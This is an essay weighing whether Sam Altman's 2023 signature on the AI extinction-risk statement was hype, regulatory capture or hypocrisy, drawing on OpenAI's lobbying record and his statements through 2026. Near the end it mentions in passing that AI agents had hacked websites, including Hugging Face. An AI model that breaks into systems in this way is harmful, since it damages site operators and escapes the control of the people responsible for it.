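Altman gave his 2015 warning before OpenAI was founded. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the same point about the leaders of AI companies in general. He adds that experts without ties to big companies are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or higher. Brauner and Chan also pointed out that most signatories of the statement were academics who did not work for industry. And if signing was good for sales, it is odd that the heads of Microsoft and Google and every leader of Meta did not sign, though Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, did.

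All this is strong evidence that the AI industry did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about Altman's motives, because a professor's sincerity is not evidence of Altman's. He may have believed the warning since 2015 and found by 2023 that it was also good for business. Even if he believed it, he could still choose when to voice it, how loudly, and which policies to propose alongside it.

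Alexander calls the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false", and they do look false as accounts of a plot. But a sincere warning can lead to a rule that shuts out small companies just as easily as a cynical warning can, so his evidence about motives does not settle whether licensing would favour OpenAI.

Better evidence would come from occasions when Altman's possible aims conflict. Hype would be a poor explanation if he gave colleagues the same warnings in private, and a better one if his warnings grew stronger before each round of fundraising and weaker when customers became alarmed. A company's response to a specific bill is even more revealing, because the company has to accept or resist a definite burden.

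| Main aim | Expected response to a specific bill |
|---|---|
| Reduce the risk of extinction | Support effective rules, even expensive ones |
| Keep rivals out | Support rules that cost rivals more, and oppose the rest |
| Delay regulation | Praise regulation in general and oppose most actual bills |

OpenAI's lobbying is therefore better evidence than Altman's public statements. OpenAI's position on a single bill will rarely settle the matter, since a company can sincerely think a particular rule is badly written, but a pattern over several years is harder to explain that way. Budgets and legislative agendas from before and after May 2023 are the useful records for judging the charge of distraction.

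### The capture charge in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and his complaint was about new state laws rather than the 2023 statement. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

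Sacks used the charge to argue against regulation, while others use it to argue for regulation that the companies do not write. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

By July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a detailed proposal for regulating the most advanced models. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. All three proposals targeted a small class of very powerful models, much like the 2023 threshold. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification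 process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". This is the same fixed-cost argument as before, and Altman's exemption addresses it only for developers who stay below the threshold.

The charge of hype returned that September, when Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan to control superintelligence. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that many people saw this as either a blunder or "fear marketing" in the weeks before Anthropic's initial public offering. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accused AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

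The same month, Altman called the risk of extinction "unacceptable" but said he did not know how anyone could arrive at a figure such as 10 percent. He also said that OpenAI would not go public that year (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026), so an imminent public offering cannot explain his remarks, though OpenAI would still need investors as a private company.

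Writers still cite the 2023 signature. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong called Altman, Amodei and Hassabis perhaps the three most influential industry figures to sign. He also repeated an old mistake by describing the statement as a call to take AI "as seriously" as pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* opens with the same three signatures but almost reverses the charge of hype. It argues that the founders told the public their product could replace people or worse, and now "seem baffled when people take them at their word", which would mean the warning has been bad advertising.

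## The charge of hypocrisy, and the record to December 2026

Critics who call Altman a hypocrite need to show that he has broken the standard he signed, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They don't need to show that he signed the statement to impress investors or shape the law, because a person can sincerely believe a warning and still ignore it.

Critics complain that he went on building AI, that OpenAI resisted binding rules, and that he later played the danger down and asked the public for calm. Some of this conduct is hard to reconcile with the statement he signed, but much of it conflicts only with promises that readers assumed he had made.

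### Signing and continuing to build

Futurism responded to Altman's signature with "Yes, we're LOLing", and said he was probably "doing more than anyone else alive" to create advanced AI. Two days after CAIS published the statement, NewsBusters ran *HYPOCRISY! Big Tech Warns of ‘Extinction’ Risk…Continue Developing AI* (2023). The article said the signatories wanted to make regulation a "global priority", though the statement calls for neither regulation nor a halt.

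At the Bloomberg conference in June 2023, where he also defended his capability threshold, Altman explained why he didn't stop developing AI. He expected it to bring better education and medical care to everyone on Earth, and faster scientific progress. "I think it'd be good to end poverty," he said, and he did not want to stop a technology that could do it. He said GPT-4 was no threat to humanity, but asked "how sure are we that GPT-9 won't be?" Fast Company Middle East quoted him as saying that even a small chance of something really bad "deserves attention". The Miami Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ‘most important step yet’* reports that he argued in the same interview that the benefits outweigh the costs but that "we're going to have to manage the risk to get there".

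This position is consistent with the statement, which calls for reducing a risk but leaves open whether to take that risk at all. Its weakness is that it compares building AI with never building it, when many critics would prefer to build it later.

Two people can both accept the statement and disagree about whether to keep building AI. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, and a year's delay spent on safety research would cut that to 0.9 percent. The delay would save eight million lives in expectation, but it would also postpone AI's benefits by a year. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would save lives on balance only if advanced AI could prevent less than about 13 percent of those deaths. These figures are invented and leave out future generations, whose interests would weigh heavily in favour of delay.

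Another common defence is that if OpenAI stopped alone, others would do the work instead, perhaps less carefully. Altman did not use it in that answer. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had used a version of it in May 2023 to explain why he hadn't signed the March 2023 pause letter, saying "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't".

Every company can make this argument about every other, and then nobody stops. The argument is a good reason to seek an agreement under which they all slow down together, but it hardly excuses a company that carries on without seeking one. It also assumes that OpenAI's pace has no effect on its rivals, which is doubtful for a company near the front. Altman had less right than most people to use the Chinese version of the argument, because he said at the Bloomberg conference that he suspected cooperation with China was possible.

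Continuing to build AI does not, by itself, conflict with the statement Altman signed. It would if OpenAI added to the risk while treating the work of reducing it as an afterthought, but critics need evidence about the company's priorities to show that.

In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders repeated the demand to stop in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026), he based the letter on the companies' own published promises. A specific promise supports a charge of hypocrisy much better than the 2023 statement does, because the statement contains none.

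### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

Critics who say that OpenAI resisted binding rules can cite records that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described these records in June 2023. They concern the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which was then a draft.

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. They worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." It asked them to drop an amendment that would have put ChatGPT-like systems in the category if people could mistake their output for human work. It also wanted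 exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not include that amendment, and it gave the makers of large general-purpose models fewer duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

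The latest meeting that Perrigo described took place on 31 March 2023, two months before Altman signed the statement, so these records cannot show that he lobbied against the statement after signing it. The disputed rules also had little to do with extinction. They covered systems like GPT-3, which would not have needed a licence under Altman's own proposals of May 2023.

The records are harder to reconcile with Altman's general calls for regulation, which he was making in several capitals that spring. In London in May he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he later said it had no plans to leave. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but opposed any proposal to make them a legal minimum.

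### California's SB 1047

OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024 is harder to excuse, because that bill did deal with catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February. It covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*. Developers would have had to test these systems for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down. These duties resembled the ones Altman had proposed in June 2023 for models above his capability threshold.

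On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He wrote that the company supported the aim of developing the most advanced systems safely, but that the federal government should make the rules. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, that the officials who understand them work in federal agencies, and that states competing for those experts would spread them too thinly. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

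Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. Kwon did object to giving enforcement to California's attorney general and a new state board, but he did not argue that the tests were unnecessary or unworkable.

Preferring federal law is reasonable, and many people with no stake in OpenAI do, but it is a weaker reason to oppose a state bill when no equivalent federal law exists. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would have given legal backing to the government's new AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to AI research resources, and the last was about education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model before releasing it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, then vetoed SB 1047.

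A signatory of the 2023 statement can oppose a particular bill that he thinks would work badly, so the letter does not contradict the statement. But it is hard to reconcile with what Altman had proposed a year earlier. The letter also counts against the allegation of regulatory capture, since a company that wanted rules to burden small rivals would have had little reason to fight a bill that exempted them.

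### From licensing to "disastrous"

In 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new licensing agency was his "number one" recommendation for making AI safe, as GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* reports. On 8 May 2025 he testified to a different Senate committee, at a hearing on competition with China. When its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

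Reports of this answer often make it sound worse than it was. Cruz had asked about government approval, and a company can test its models thoroughly without needing a permit to release them. But Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, introduced the full text of the hearing with a summary in which Altman applies the word to proposals that developers should vet their systems before release. The blogger thezvi quoted that summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its own systems.

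Even on the accurate reading, Altman had reversed himself, because a licence is a form of prior approval. He talked about data, chips and products, and said he was nervous about governments setting standards too early. He did not say that he still wanted licences for the most powerful models and objected only to a "heavy-handed" system covering everything else.

When Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman replied, "No, I think some policy is good." He added that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He was at least open that his views had changed, and changing your mind is not hypocrisy. thezvi's less flattering guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington, which had changed completely since 2023. Both explanations may be true, and neither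 makes his answer a breach of the 2023 statement.

### The Illinois liability bill

In 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier bill on catastrophic risk, supported an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for a catastrophe. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, on 4 February, according to PPC Land. The developer of an advanced model would not be liable if the model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would include cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

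Liability gives companies a reason to pay for precautions. Suppose a safety measure costs $5 million and halves a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $2 billion of damage. The measure cuts expected damage by $10 million, so a company that would have to pay for the accident saves money by adopting it. A company with the shield saves $5 million by skipping it, if no court would call the omission reckless. Liability cannot deter extinction directly, because no one would survive to sue, but many precautions against a smaller disaster also guard against a larger one.

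OpenAI said that the bill's approach reduces "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while letting people and businesses use them. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but two law professors with no such interest were just as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on whether a company meant to cause harm. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. Munis found nothing in the bill to enforce the safety plan.

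OpenAI's lobbying on this bill comes closer than any of its other lobbying to conflicting with the sentence Altman signed. The bill concerned mass deaths from AI, including deaths from engineered weapons, one of the routes to extinction that Hendrycks had described to reporters in 2023. By reducing liability for such deaths, it would have weakened an incentive to prevent them. OpenAI could still think that the safety plans would do more good than the reduced liability would do harm, but that is hard to believe when there was no enforcement.

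In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Its new law also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Altman had asked for external audits in 2023.

### Fear, and a call for calm

The complaint that Altman later played down the danger rests largely on the 2025 hearing. thezvi found almost no mention of catastrophic risks in it and none of existential ones. If Altman thought that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, he missed a good opportunity to say so to the people who could make it one. That omission is harder to reconcile with his signature than the word "disastrous" is. But his tone seems to have depended on his audience. On a podcast the same year, he compared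 the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and described scientists looking at their creation and asking, "what have we done?"

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside, according to a criminal complaint. Altman wrote in a blog post that afternoon that the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that AI should be under democratic control. He also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" so that there would be "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

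The technology journalist Casey Newton replied in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, condemned the violence and said that Altman's warnings did not mean he deserved it. But he cited the 2015 blog post and the 2023 signature as examples of AI executives themselves making the debate about AI more heated over the past decade. He asked whether we shouldn't expect people to "(non-violently) freak out" if AI really might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

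Capital Brief also uses the signature this way, remarking that the executives signed voluntarily and that "Nobody held a gun to their heads."

Altman's call for calm does not conflict with the 2023 statement, and Newton overstates the tension between calm and alarm. Health officials treat a pandemic as an emergency and still ask people not to panic. Altman also repeated in the same post that the fear was justified.

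Newton's better point was that OpenAI had resisted democratic control. Altman had written that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies, but when legislatures tried to regulate AI, Newton wrote, "OpenAI has fought them at every turn." He cited the EU's AI Act, SB 1047 and the Illinois bill. He added that OpenAI had sent a sheriff to serve a subpoena at the home of an advocate for SB 53, a later California transparency bill, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was influencing nonprofits.

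"At every turn" is an exaggeration if OpenAI's account is right. The company told Munis that it had worked with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks with penalties. Still, judging by the record up to that spring, OpenAI seems to praise regulation in general but resist most of the bills that would bind it.

### Altman's statements in September 2026

Altman's public position changed again that summer. The international forum he proposed in July was closer to his 2023 licensing plan than to his 2025 testimony. On 2 September he praised a voluntary federal review of Astra, OpenAI's next model, as a "productive process". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking abilities "critical", a level at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards before release. A voluntary review is much weaker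 than a licence because the company can decline it.

Nine days later he gave an interview to Fortune. AI agents had recently hacked websites including Hugging Face, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Altman did not think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and on understanding what its models are doing. Asked why he didn't sit down with Amodei, Hassabis and Musk to agree on a plan, he said, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He also said he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

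He then wrote on X that humanity must avoid both losing control of AI and having a single person, company or country use it to gain enormous power. Scribner reported that he wanted safety techniques to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities". These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that he had settled into playing down the risk. They are also much more specific than the sentence he signed in 2023.

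A pact would address the old worry that if one company stops alone, others will carry on the work. But Oreskovic noted that it was unclear whether the pact would mean a full halt or a slowdown, or how anyone would monitor the companies. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. AI executives had earlier raised the problem of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

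If Altman slows OpenAI down under such a pact, he will do far more than the 2023 statement requires. If OpenAI instead pushes much further without the safety progress he described, critics will have a stronger case for hypocrisy than the signature ever gave them, because this time he named a condition his own company must meet.
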